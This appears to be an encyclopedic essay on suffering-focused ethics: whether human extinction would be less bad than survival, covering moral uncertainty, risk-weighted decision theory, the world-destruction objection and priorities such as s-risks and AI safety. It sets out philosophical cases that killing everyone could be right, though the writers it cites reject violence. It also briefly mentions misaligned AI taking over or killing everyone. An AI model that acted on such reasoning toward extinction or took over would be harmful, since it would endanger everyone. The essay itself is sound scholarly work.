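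In the example with three futures, someone with equal credence in weights of 1 and 10 on suffering gets an expected value of 0.5 × 47.6 − 0.5 × 46.9 = 0.35, so survival is very slightly better than extinction. But this assumes that both views value a unit of happiness equally and disagree about how bad suffering is. If they instead agreed about suffering, and the second view (the one with a weight of 10) valued a unit of happiness a tenth as much as the first, survival would be worth 5.81 − 10.5, or about −4.7, on the second view.

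| What the two views agree on | Value at weight 1 | Value at weight 10 | Average at 50% credence in weight 10 | Average at 80% credence in weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value of happiness | 47.6 | −46.9 | 0.35 | −28.0 |
| The badness of suffering | 47.6 | −4.7 | 21.5 | 5.8 |

At 80 percent credence, whether survival is good depends on how the views are put on a common scale. If the scale gives happiness the same value under each view, the person should act as if her suffering weight were 8.2. That is above the break-even weight of 5.5, so survival is bad. If the scale gives suffering the same value under each view, she should act as if her weight were about 3.6, so survival is good.

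Rozendal finds the same problem with equal credence in the two views. A happy life counts 0.55 times as much as an equally miserable one under one way of averaging, and 0.18 times as much under the other. The first method seems to unfairly favor total utilitarianism, because anyone with 50 percent credence in it would have a suffering weight of at most 2, however extreme the other view was. The second method gives too much influence to extreme suffering-focused views, since 1 percent credence in a weight of 1,000, with the rest in a weight of 1, produces an average weight of about 11.

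A third method rescales the theories so that their values vary equally across all the options. If survival and extinction are the only options, both theories have the same stakes, and the person follows whichever one has more than half of their credence. With more options, the result depends on which futures are on the list and how likely each one is, and Rozendal sees no non-arbitrary way to settle that.

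Averaging fails altogether if one view gives suffering infinite weight. Suppose someone has 99 percent credence in total utilitarianism and 1 percent in a view on which the suffering in the example is infinitely bad. Her average is minus infinity, and it would be the same if that 1 percent were one in a trillion. If she also had some credence in a view on which survival was infinitely good, the average would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

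Rozendal sets aside views on which happiness can never outweigh suffering, because they seem implausible and favour extinction regardless of population size. But an implausible view can still deserve some credence. Someone could ignore views below a certain credence, though any cutoff would be hard to justify.

Strict negative utilitarianism does not have to cause this problem. If it treats suffering as being as bad as total utilitarianism does, and gives happiness no value, survival is worth −10.5 on that view. Extinction would then have the higher average value only for someone with more than about 82 percent credence in strict negative utilitarianism. A lexical view with a threshold is harder to include in the average, because it gives ordinary happiness some value.

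### Total and asymmetric views in a vast future

Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord argued in 2017 that, when we average across moral views, total utilitarianism outweighs several rivals as populations grow. For example, adding people can change average welfare only by a limited amount, but it can change total welfare without limit. The size of the future might therefore seem to settle the matter in favour of total utilitarianism.

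Rozendal points out that the stakes also grow without limit on asymmetric views, which count miserable lives more than happy ones. Rozendal's thesis uses invented futures to compare total utilitarianism with a view that counts happy lives a tenth as much as miserable ones.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Value on total utilitarianism | Value on the asymmetric view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utopia | 10^24 | 10^18 | About 10^24 | About 10^23 |
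| Decent and big | 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 | −4 × 10^23 |
| Plateau | 10^18 | 10^17 | 9 × 10^17 | 0 |
| Flawed realisation | 10^18 | 10^18 | 0 | −9 × 10^17 |
| Dystopia | 10^18 | 10^24 | About −10^24 | About −10^24 |

Both views rank utopia above extinction and dystopia below it. They conflict when a future contains between one and ten times as much happiness as suffering, as the decent and big future does. With equal credence in both views, that future has an expected value of +5 × 10^22 if suffering is equally bad on both, and −1.75 × 10^24 if happiness is equally good on both. A larger population would make both figures larger in magnitude, but it wouldn't help determine which scale is right.

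Rozendal thinks scope neglect, our tendency to treat very different large numbers as if they were much the same, explains why some people may feel that a disagreement this large shouldn't be settled by averaging. If two theories can be compared at all, they can be compared in the same way when the numbers are astronomical. The thesis concludes that the future looks positive to someone who has high credence in total utilitarianism, accepts fragile conclusions and thinks moral theories are comparable, and that otherwise "all bets are off".

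Uncertainty about the suffering weight also tends to favour pessimism. Rozendal considers it unreasonable to value creating happy lives more than avoiding equally miserable ones, so any credence not given to a weight of 1 goes to a higher weight. Mogensen likewise warns that asymmetries among the possible theories may bias judgments towards pessimism. Someone who also values knowledge or art for its own sake has a reason to be less pessimistic.

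### Surviving now and deciding later

Extinction is permanent, while people who survive can learn more and change their minds. MacAskill has written that if we continue to exist, we can always let ourselves go extinct later. Nick Bostrom argues that because we are so unsure of our ultimate aims, we should preserve our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. Both appeal to option value, the value of keeping a choice open until we know more.

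Being able to foresee a bad future and stop before it begins can make a large difference. At a weight of 10, the flourishing future is worth +90, the mixed one −80 and the bad one −599. If people could find out which one they were heading for, they would continue only towards the flourishing future, so survival would be worth 0.5 × 90 = 45 instead of −46.9.

But whoever controls the bad future may not want to stop it. Rozendal, developing a point that Brauner and Grosse-Holz also make, argues that people would need both the power to change course and the motivation to do so for everyone's sake. People that capable, coordinated and compassionate would probably have created a good future anyway. The worst futures are more likely to come from people who have great power but lack wisdom or cannot cooperate. If the people in the mixed future would stop but those in the bad one would not, survival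 is worth 45 − 59.9 = −14.9, still worse than extinction.

The people in the mixed future might not stop either. If they weighed happiness and suffering equally, they would value their future at +10 and see no reason to end it. Option value is therefore smaller for someone if future decision-makers are unlikely to share their values.

Rozendal accepts that the option of extinction has a little value. A wise society might discover that extinction was the only way to prevent terrible suffering, or a small group of altruists might be able to end a bad future without risking something worse. But if a small group could cause extinction, another could use the same power to end a wonderful future.

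Future people might also use what they learn to improve the world instead of ending it. This possibility is a good reason to be more optimistic about what happens if humanity survives, but an estimate of how good the future will be should already include it.

### Risk aversion

Even someone who is certain that happiness and suffering count equally might be unwilling to gamble on survival. Suppose a donor can either ensure that 49 more happy people exist or take an even chance of creating 100 or none. The gamble has an expected value of 50 happy lives, but choosing the 49 seems reasonable.

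The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that allows this, called risk-weighted expected utility. Start with a function R that turns each probability into a number between 0 and 1. The weight of an outcome is then

R(chance of an outcome at least this good) − R(chance of a better outcome).

If R(x) = x^k and k is above 1, bad outcomes get more weight than their probabilities and good ones get less. At k = 2, for example, the even chance of 100 happy lives is worth only as much as 25 happy lives for certain, because 0.5² × 100 = 25. The table applies the theory to the three futures, with happiness and suffering counted equally.

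| Future | Value | Probability | Weight at k = 2 | Weight at k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 99 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Mixed | 10 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Bad | −59 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Weighted total | | 47.6 | 19.1 | −8.2 |

A total utilitarian who is averse enough to risk should therefore consider the empty universe better. In this example, that requires strong risk aversion, with k somewhere above 3.

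#### Pettigrew's argument

Much milder aversion can be enough if a very good future is unlikely. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) observes that efforts to secure a long happy future also raise the chance of a long miserable one, even if by less. In the later version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), he considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life.

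| Future | Value | Probability | Weight at k = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 10^−8 |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | Nearly 99% | 0.984 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 0.016 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1.6 × 10^−7 |

Suppose a donation could raise or lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 without changing the relative probabilities of the other futures. Lowering it would add about a billion happy years in expectation. But someone with k = 1.6, who would rather create 35 happy lives for certain than take an even chance of 100 or none, should prefer to raise the chance of extinction. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but it gets only a sixteenth of the weight.

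Pettigrew found that the result held for k of 1.5 or more across a wide range of extinction probabilities. It could reverse if the happy future had other value, such as art and knowledge, with no counterpart in the miserable one. For the result to reverse at k = 1.6, art and knowledge would have to make the happy future more than about 8.5 times as valuable.

The result also depends on how unlikely both extremes are. If the long happy future had a 10 percent chance and the long miserable one a 0.1 percent chance, the happy one would still be a hundred times as likely, but at k = 1.6 it would get about 16 times the weight of the miserable one, and preventing extinction would be better. Raising the chance of the best outcome to the power of 1.6 shrinks it drastically when it is very small, whereas a small chance of the worst outcome counts only about 1.6 times as much. Pettigrew's argument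 therefore has much less force for someone who thinks a wonderful future is fairly likely.

Pettigrew also suggests that people who don't mind risk should still avoid it on behalf of others. For example, a lead hiker shouldn't take a roped party up through bad weather for the view if some members would rather descend. Most people are fairly risk-averse, so perhaps everyone should choose cautiously when their decisions affect future generations. He thinks these conclusions must be wrong but can't identify where the argument fails. He presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a top priority.

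#### Replies to the argument

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply in *The Monist*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) deny that we usually need to adopt other people's attitudes to risk. They think a duty not to expose people to serious risks without their consent would explain the intuition about the hiker more naturally, though they don't claim we have such a duty. It would also explain the intuition that a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the doctor doesn't know how the patient feels about risk in general.

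Deferring to everyone's risk aversion can also make the outcome worse. In a case from Mogensen, a draw from 100 numbered tickets determines the welfare of Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have k = 2.

| Tickets | Afryea under policy A | Beom-seok under policy A | Afryea under policy B | Beom-seok under policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 90–99 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

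Both prefer policy B, which gives Afryea 2 for certain and Beom-seok a 10 percent chance of 5 instead of an 11 percent chance of 2. But the two policies produce the same total welfare whichever ticket comes up. If policy A also gave each of them a tiny bonus, it would be certain to produce more total welfare, and both would still prefer B. Anyone who respects their attitudes to risk must then choose B, even though it is certain to produce less total welfare.

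It is also hard to defer to future people's attitudes to risk, because our choices affect who will exist and what attitudes they will have. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The first child would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up to dislike risk. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. If she defers to the attitude of the child she has, she should have waited if she had the first child, and she should have gambled on the first if she had the second.

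These replies don't help a total utilitarian who is risk-averse on her own account. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer that she could make a miserable future less likely without making extinction more likely, for example by working to prevent permanent totalitarianism. Whatever her attitude to risk, reducing the chance of misery by a given amount is better if it makes a good future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. Realistic ways of hastening extinction, such as war, could also make a miserable future more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that extinction sooner might still be better than extinction later if those were the only options.

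#### Why caution can count against waiting

Risk aversion can also undermine the case for surviving now and deciding later. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets, ours and one that humans cannot yet reach. There is a 70 percent chance that every civilisation becomes a utopia, worth +100, and a 30 percent chance that every civilisation becomes a dystopia, worth −100. At k = 2, the chance of utopia is given a weight of 0.7² = 0.49, so a civilisation is worth 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 100 = −2, which is worse than an empty planet, worth 0.

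If humans die out now, the gamble still happens on the other planet, and its value is −2. If they wait, they have an even chance of learning how to reach the other planet and prevent its civilisation from arising, after which they will die out themselves. Waiting halves the chances of utopia and dystopia there, but it reduces the weight on utopia by three quarters, from 0.49 to 0.12, and the weight on dystopia by less than half, from 0.51 to 0.28. The value of waiting is about −15.5, so the risk-averse person should not wait, even though waiting might let humans prevent a gamble she thinks is bad.

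Someone who wants to minimise suffering would wait, because waiting reduces the chance of a dystopia on the other planet from 30 to 15 percent. Being averse to suffering and being averse to risk can therefore lead to opposite decisions.

#### Risk and the rest of the universe

Mogensen shows that ordinary expected utility theory may also require a particular attitude to risk. When gambles can have infinitely many outcomes, natural extensions of the theory's axioms imply that utility has an upper and a lower limit. Total welfare has no such limits, so utility cannot always rise in proportion to it.

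He considers an S-shaped utility function. Someone who uses it should avoid risks if the universe as a whole is good and seek them if it is bad. Whether she should gamble on humanity's survival could then depend on how much suffering exists on distant planets that humans will never affect. However, if the curve is gentle enough, even human extinction might change total welfare too little for the limits on utility to matter.

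### If nobody can tell whether survival is good

All these methods require probabilities for the possible futures, and the evidence for those probabilities may be too weak to rely on. Rozendal gives the example of Tom, a terminally ill man. A medical facility cures the patients in one ward and tortures those in the other, and a friend has an hour to choose Tom's ward. The friend's only clue is that an employee in Ward A is vegetarian and may therefore be less willing to take part in torture. That makes Ward A very slightly more promising, but it seems absurd to say the friend is obliged to choose it.

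Two people can make the same estimate from very different amounts of evidence. After 30 draws from an urn, a few more will hardly change anyone's estimate of what it contains, but after one draw they could change it completely. Estimates of the far future are more like the estimate after one draw. A single exchange of comments about Michael Dickens's inputs raised the break-even weight from 5 to 50.

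Rozendal thinks we should still act on our best guess. A more radical view, often called cluelessness, is that we have no best guess. For example, someone might think the evidence is compatible with any break-even weight from 1 to 100 and gives no reason to favour one over another. If her own suffering weight is 10, survival is good on some of these estimates and bad on others, and she has no grounds for choosing between them.

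Being unsure whether survival is better than extinction doesn't make them equally good. If they were equally good, any small advantage would make one better. Suppose instead that survival could be worth anything from −100 to +100. Adding a benefit of 1 changes the range to −99 to +101, so survival could still be good or bad. Saving the lives of people alive today therefore can't settle whether preventing extinction is good if the effects on the far future still count.

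Someone in this position could ignore the far future and act on the effects she can foresee, including the deaths and grief of people now alive. She would then have strong reasons to prevent a catastrophe, but she would need to justify ignoring the largest effects of her actions. Doing nothing is not neutral either, because it leaves the risk of extinction unchanged.

She could also look for actions that are good whether or not survival is good. Rozendal argues that reducing the risks of nuclear war and pandemics may be one. Most such disasters would disrupt civilisation without killing everyone, and the survivors might face more conflict and authoritarian rule. Suppose extinction would be 46.9 units better than survival, and each disruption would make the future 1 unit worse. Preventing these disasters would still be good overall if disruptions were more than 46.9 times as likely as extinction.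 Rozendal doesn't know whether the real ratio is that high.

More research might help, although Rozendal doubts that moral philosophers will agree any time soon. Rozendal recommends studying what the future might contain before trying to settle the ethics, but admits that useful evidence will be hard to find.

### What people believe

During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (17 to 23 March 2025), users considered whether, "on the margin", it was better to work on reducing "the chance of our extinction" or on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". They could place their avatars on a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement and add a comment (*Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week*). The organisers' wrap-up, *Best of: Existential Choices Week*, shows the final vote as an image.

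We cannot tell from the vote how many people think extinction would be good. "Our" referred to all intelligent life that originated on Earth, so the loss of all humans would not count as extinction if AI systems survived. The participants were forum users who chose to vote, and they interpreted the question differently.

In *Discussion Thread: Existential Choices Debate Week*, participants gave very different reasons for similar votes, and one wrote, "I genuinely have no idea." One user favoured reducing extinction risk mostly because improving the future seemed too difficult. Another thought that more moral views would recommend preventing extinction than would recommend any particular way of shaping the future. On the other side, some participants expected the future to be bad, while others wanted to make a good future better. A few gave suffering priority or saw no value in creating happy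 people.

Rozendal cites unpublished data on opinion beyond the forum from the psychologists Lucius Caviola and Stefan Schubert. The data suggest that most people would want to prevent extinction if humanity would otherwise have a long and glorious future. Because that condition assumes the future will be good, the data provide little evidence about what people would want if they expected great suffering or didn't know what to expect.

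## Whether these views support causing extinction, and what their holders advise

A person can judge that human extinction would be less bad than survival without being committed to causing it. But critics of negative utilitarianism argue that its supporters cannot make this distinction, because on their theory the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering.

### The world-destruction objection

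Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, imagines a ruler whose weapon can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so using the weapon is certain to reduce suffering. A negative utilitarian ruler would therefore have a duty to use it. Smart takes it for granted that this would be wicked, and says that a utilitarian who also values happiness can explain why by pointing to the enjoyment the victims would have had.

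Smart was answering Karl Popper, who had proposed two other principles alongside reducing suffering, roughly that we should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny. The ruler, whom Smart calls a "benevolent world-exploder", might seem to violate both. Smart replies that the rule against tyranny is justified by the misery tyranny causes in the long run, and that if everyone were dead, no one would be left to suffer it. He also thinks that anyone who took negative utilitarianism seriously would let it override the two principles, even if they needed no further justification.

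The second reply assumes too much. Someone can hold that only suffering makes an outcome bad and also that it is wrong to kill innocent people to get a better outcome. That person isn't a negative utilitarian in Smart's sense, but her view is still suffering-focused. The objection therefore applies only to consequentialist versions of these views, which hold that the right act is the one with the best results.

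Some philosophers have changed the theory to avoid the objection. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) counts frustrated needs, including the need not to suffer, instead of suffering alone. A change like this can help only if killing people frustrates another of their needs and that need has enough weight.

### Whether total utilitarianism has the same problem

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that total utilitarianism can also require killing everyone. The philosopher Dale Jamieson noted in 1984 that a total utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive and replacing them with equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived. If the replacements would be even slightly happier in total, killing everyone becomes a duty.

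The two theories sometimes differ on when killing is right. Suppose humanity would go on to experience 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and its replacements would experience 150 and 30. Replacing humanity would be better according to total utilitarianism, because happiness minus suffering would be 120 instead of 90. If these are the only two options, the killing would be wrong according to negative utilitarianism, because it would triple the suffering.

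Negative utilitarianism also implies that one should painlessly kill everyone in a paradise if they would otherwise have some brief, mild pain. Under total utilitarianism, one should kill everyone even in a paradise with no suffering if slightly happier beings would replace them.

The parallel holds for the killing itself. In both cases the victims want to live and have done nothing to lose their right to, so a total utilitarian who calls Smart's ruler a murderer faces the same charge. But the killing that total utilitarianism supports leaves a world full of happy beings, while Smart's ruler leaves an empty one. Someone who finds the empty world much worse has a reason to prefer total utilitarianism that doesn't depend on the violence. Knutsson treats that complaint separately from the objection to killing. It is much the same as Ord's objection about the utopia reduced to muzak and potatoes.

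Knutsson goes further and finds the total utilitarian's killing more objectionable. Killing seems easiest to accept when it prevents something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to murder people, and creating extra happiness seems a much weaker justification. These examples don't fit Smart's case well, though. The animal benefits from its death, and the officer shoots an attacker, whereas the ruler kills billions of people who threaten nobody and mostly would not want to die.

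A total utilitarian might answer that her theory recommends killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson points out that nobody has said how to count possible situations. He also doubts that, in the real world, a case for killing everyone without replacing them is more likely to arise than a case for killing everyone and replacing them. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a total utilitarian, has written warmly about wiser and happier beings replacing humans, perhaps blissful robots living throughout space, though Knutsson doesn't think Tännsjö has ever advocated killing anyone to achieve this.

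Knutsson doubts that positive wellbeing exists. When he examines his own best moments, such as major accomplishments, he finds mainly relief. If he is right, the two theories never disagree, because there is no happiness for total utilitarians to add. Few people will accept that premise, but his comparison of the theories doesn't depend on it.

### Why suffering-focused writers reject violence

The most direct reason against causing extinction is that people have a right not to be killed. Someone who accepts this right can conclude that killing everyone would be wrong without forecasting the far future, and can condemn both Smart's ruler and the total utilitarian's replacement scheme.

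Vinding gives a more practical reason. He thinks reducing suffering almost certainly requires a firm commitment to non-violence, though not one that rules out defence against aggressors. He also rejects hatred of humanity, which he considers very unlikely to help anyone who suffers. David Pearce likewise sees no practical benefit in contemplating the destruction of civilisation.

Using violence to cause extinction would probably fail to prevent suffering. Most disasters that could kill everyone are far more likely to leave survivors, so the attempt would cause enormous suffering and leave the survivors poorer and more frightened, and they might still settle space.

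Succeeding in causing extinction could also make things worse. Wild animals, extraterrestrials or a later species might suffer more without humans. Even if all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again. If AI killed everyone, it might then create astronomical numbers of minds, which Knutsson considers a strong reason for negative utilitarians not to want AI to cause extinction. He also lists opposing considerations, including that humans might spread suffering through space themselves. But a person would need great confidence about all of this to think that killing billions of people would reduce suffering.

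A stranger argument relies on decision theories that treat a person's own choice as evidence about what similar people will choose. The universe may contain a vast number of agents who have different values but face similar decisions. Someone who decided to kill everyone for the sake of her values should think it more likely that others will do terrible things for the sake of theirs. One choice is weak evidence, but with enough such agents the expected harm could be greater than the harm she hoped to prevent. The argument applies equally to total utilitarians, but not to people of either view who consider only what their choices cause.

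#### What cooperation can achieve

People who give suffering extra weight are probably a minority among those who will shape the future, so they need other people's help. Knutsson thinks both negative and total utilitarians have strong tactical reasons to compromise, partly because it makes them more likely to achieve their most important goals.

Such a compromise could sacrifice little happiness. In the invented example with three futures, survival brings 58.1 units of expected happiness and 10.5 of expected suffering, and 6 of those 10.5 units come from the bad future. Suppose everyone agrees to safeguards that would halve the suffering in the bad future but reduce expected happiness by one unit. Survival then brings 57.1 units of expected happiness and 7.5 of expected suffering.

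| | Value of survival at weight 1 | Value of survival at weight 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 47.6 | −46.9 |
| With safeguards | 49.6 | −17.9 |

Both sides prefer the safeguards, although the person with a weight of 10 still considers an empty universe better. She gains far more from the agreement than the total utilitarian does. But she can't expect people to make agreements with her if they suspect she would kill them given the chance.

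Moral uncertainty strengthens the case against violence. Someone who is fairly confident in negative utilitarianism should still give some credence to views on which killing innocent people is among the worst things anyone can do. She might also have misjudged how happiness compares with suffering, and nobody could correct the mistake after extinction. Option value counts against an irreversible act even if, as Rozendal and others argue, it is small.

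These practical reasons don't apply to Smart's imaginary case, in which the weapon is certain to work. If nothing would replace humanity, a strict negative utilitarian has to accept that killing everyone would be right or change her theory. Knutsson denies that she can avoid this choice by adopting rules or habits of character that would stop her from killing. Even if those habits were the best ones to have, her theory would still imply that killing everyone was the right act.

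### Acts that Knutsson considers permissible

Knutsson (2022), in the draft paper *Permissible moderate paths to human extinction*, asks what someone may do if she thinks extinction would be less bad than survival, thinks some things are more important than preventing extinction, or has no firm opinion. "Less bad" doesn't mean "good" here, and the views he defends don't involve wanting humanity to die out or being pleased at the prospect.

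The paper covers only what he calls moderate acts. It doesn't discuss killing everyone, sabotage or forced sterilisation, which a few people have defended online.

Knutsson's main examples are decisions about priorities. He would rather a government spent money on preventing the extreme violence that people suffer today than on settling space and deflecting asteroids. He thinks it is permissible to say so in public, to advise officials to do this, or to take part in the decision as an official. Another example is a medical technology that could relieve a great deal of illness but carries some risk of extinction. Someone who thinks extinction would be less bad than survival may reasonably consider a higher risk acceptable than others would.

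The argument has three steps.

1. Publishing a book, advising a minister and working in research are generally permissible.
2. People also seek influence in more dubious ways, such as trading favours or leaving out relevant information. Knutsson doesn't defend these, but if they are permissible for others, they are permissible for people with these views about extinction too.
3. Nothing about the views themselves makes an otherwise permissible act wrong.

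Most of the paper defends the third step. To the objection that the views are dangerous, Knutsson replies that the opposite view can be dangerous too. Nick Bostrom has discussed preventive imprisonment and constant surveillance of the whole world population as ways to reduce existential risk. Another objection is that people with these views would be infiltrating the institutions they work for. Knutsson answers that they need not hide or misrepresent anything. He accepts that a job can limit what they may do, so an astronomer paid to watch for asteroids must not ignore one because of her opinions about extinction.

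The argument is convincing for ordinary spending choices. Every donor leaves nearly all good causes unfunded, and someone who pays for pain relief instead of asteroid detection hasn't wronged anybody. The argument is less convincing for a person who chooses an influential job because she hopes to make extinction more likely. Knutsson says his reasoning doesn't require such an aim, since a person can give extinction less weight than others do.

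One of Vinding's arguments makes it harder to distinguish allowing harm from causing it. He observes that hardly anyone would accept $100 in return for an hour of someone else's torture, yet most people don't feel obliged to give up $100 to prevent an hour of torture. The outcomes are nearly the same, so he suspects a bias that makes us too lenient about harm we fail to prevent. If failing to prevent a death were as wrong as killing, declining to fund extinction prevention would look much more serious to anyone who thinks extinction is terrible. People who think killing is worse have to give it moral significance beyond its outcome, for example by appealing to a right not to be killed.

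### The side effects of preventing extinction

Someone who thinks extinction would be less bad than survival may still have reason to support work that prevents it, because that work has other effects. Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss two of these effects in the third part of their article.

The first is that it prevents global catastrophes, which they define as disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people and cause societies to collapse. Pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change are much more likely to do this than to kill everyone. A catastrophe could start a war over scarce resources, and countries at war might race to build advanced AI without precautions. It could also interrupt a period of unusual social progress. Since we hardly understand why that progress began, we can't be confident it would start again.

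Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly calculate that preventing catastrophes that leave survivors has about half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction. They don't apply this estimate to AI, which they think is more likely to cause extinction than such a catastrophe. Paul Christiano is more hopeful about recovery. He thinks a rebuilt civilisation would regain most of its potential to do good, because continued moral reflection would probably lead it to good values again.

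The second effect is on cooperation. Preventing nuclear war requires countries to negotiate, and watching for new diseases makes governments less afraid of biological attacks. A calmer world would be less likely to end up in permanent tyranny or an arms race. These effects are largest for broad efforts to promote peace. Narrower projects may reduce extinction risk more per dollar, since fewer people work on them, but their effect on world politics is smaller and less certain.

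The estimate of one half is hard to use for someone who thinks survival is bad, because it compares two benefits and she sees preventing extinction as a harm. She has to ask whether the benefit of preventing catastrophes outweighs that harm. She might also doubt that every catastrophe makes the future worse, since a weakened civilisation might never settle space and would then create far less suffering than a thriving one.

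Lukas Gloor tentatively thinks the gains in stability and values do not make up for the greater chance of astronomical suffering. Brian Tomasik once thought preventing catastrophes could plausibly be good for negative utilitarians. He became less hopeful because some of these catastrophes have a considerable chance of causing complete extinction relative to their chance of causing only chaos. He no longer supports work on existential risks other than AI and recommends projects that more clearly reduce suffering.

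Brauner and Grosse-Holz also consider the moral view least favourable to their case. Someone with this view gives suffering very high priority, doesn't expect to change her mind and has values that most people would reject even on reflection. They conclude that she would see targeted work against extinction as roughly neutral, with great uncertainty, but would probably see preventing a takeover by misaligned AI as good, because the AI would settle space too.

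### Improving the futures in which humanity survives

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, argues that preventing existential catastrophe shouldn't be the only priority, even for people who think survival is very good. It disputes Bostrom's rule of thumb that anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe.

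The article divides the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do. The subscript b stands for doing nothing useful, and x for taking the action. Then the action's total effect is

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second is the gain from making the remaining futures better.

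Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that terrorists will cause human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also permanently make society more authoritarian and less diverse, lowering the value of the future by 5 percent. If a future in which humanity survives is worth 100 units without the government, removing the risk gains 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit, and lowering the future's value loses 1 × (100 − 95) = 5 units. The net loss is 4 units, so the government does more harm than good, though Bostrom's rule favours it.

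The rule would be safer if nearly every future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, because improving the futures in between would then matter little. The article considers three reasons to believe that futures are divided this way.

- *Decent societies might all become excellent in time.* But a dictator who lived forever might learn what was good and not care.
- *Value might have an upper limit that is easy to reach.* But misery would probably have no such limit, so futures could still differ enormously in how bad they were.
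- *The best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any other.* Whether this is true is unclear, and different groups might divide space among themselves, with only some of them using their share well.

The second possibility leads to a suffering-focused conclusion. Suppose a single solar system of wonderful lives is nearly as good as any future can be, while the badness of miserable lives keeps adding up. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, so the worst possible future would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Survival would then be bad in expectation even if the chance of the worst future were only slightly greater than one in 10^22. The article presents this as an objection to using the upper limit to defend Bostrom's rule. Anyone who finds the limit plausible has to take the implication seriously, even if they don't consider their ethics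 suffering-focused.

Better futures are worth pursuing only if the improvements last. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, this century is at least as likely to fix some values or institutions permanently as it is to bring extinction. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping exact copies of itself. Groups that settled distant stars might be able to defend them against much stronger rivals, so the first division of space could be final. The article therefore recommends spreading power widely, encouraging moral reflection before any permanent decision and temporarily banning claims to resources in space.

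None of this requires giving suffering extra weight, but doing so greatly changes which improvements matter. The table shows three changes to the invented example, assuming survival is otherwise almost certain.

| Change | Gain at weight 1 | Gain at weight 10 | Gain if only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction becomes one percentage point less likely | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Surviving futures contain a tenth more happiness | +5.8 | +5.8 | 0 |
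| Surviving futures contain a tenth less suffering | +1.1 | +10.5 | +1.1 |

Of the three changes in the table, only reducing suffering in surviving futures helps on all these views. The table can't show which change is the best use of money, because their costs may differ greatly.

### Choosing among the priorities

Knutsson and Vinding (2024) note in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* that people with these views are usually most concerned about severe suffering, not mild discomfort. The practical half of Vinding's book accordingly covers preventing s-risks, widening moral concern and using biotechnology to abolish suffering.

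Preventing s-risks has the broadest support in principle, since total utilitarians also want to avoid astronomical suffering, though they may rank it below preventing extinction if they think s-risks are very unlikely. Vinding's case relies on the size of the future. In his example of a population in which 10^24 people suffer extremely, $100 would prevent a lifetime of such suffering if it reduced the total by one part in 10^24. He admits that nobody knows whether $100 could do this. Dickens's prior also drastically shrinks estimates like this one, which multiply a tiny effect by a huge population.

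Widening moral concern to animals and digital minds would protect beings who can't protect themselves. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suspect that this work is less urgent than preventing extinction, because we know of specific dangers this century and have reasonably good ideas for reducing them, whereas new values may not last. They acknowledge that this could be wrong if values soon become fixed, which *Beyond Existential Risk* describes as fairly likely. In Dickens's model, much of the value of animal advocacy came from the chance that it would help to create hedonium, which would matter little to someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering.

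The views come closest to agreeing on AI safety, though for different reasons. Total utilitarians want to protect a future they expect to be good. Gloor supports alignment as a way to prevent suffering, especially if the work guards against near misses. A suffering-focused donor might therefore prefer research on preventing the worst outcomes to research that only makes AI more likely to do what people want.

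| View | Preventing extinction from causes other than AI | Preventing s-risks | Widening moral concern | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian who expects a good future | High priority | Worthwhile, more so if s-risks are fairly likely | Worthwhile if the change lasts | High priority |
| Suffering weight above the break-even weight | Harmful in itself, but side effects may make up for it | High priority | Good if it prevents more suffering than it creates | Good if it avoids near misses |
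| Lexical view or strict negative utilitarianism | Usually harmful in itself, unless humanity's replacement would be worse | Highest priority | Same as above, counting only the suffering that matters on the view | Same as above, with even more emphasis on the worst outcomes |
| Unsure whether survival is good | Best where it also prevents wars and collapse | High priority | Promising but uncertain | High priority if it also reduces s-risks |

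Brauner and Grosse-Holz recommend that people who want to improve the long-term future together fund all these kinds of work, with each person choosing what suits her abilities. They suggest that those who give suffering very high priority focus on efforts that don't have preventing extinction as a main goal.
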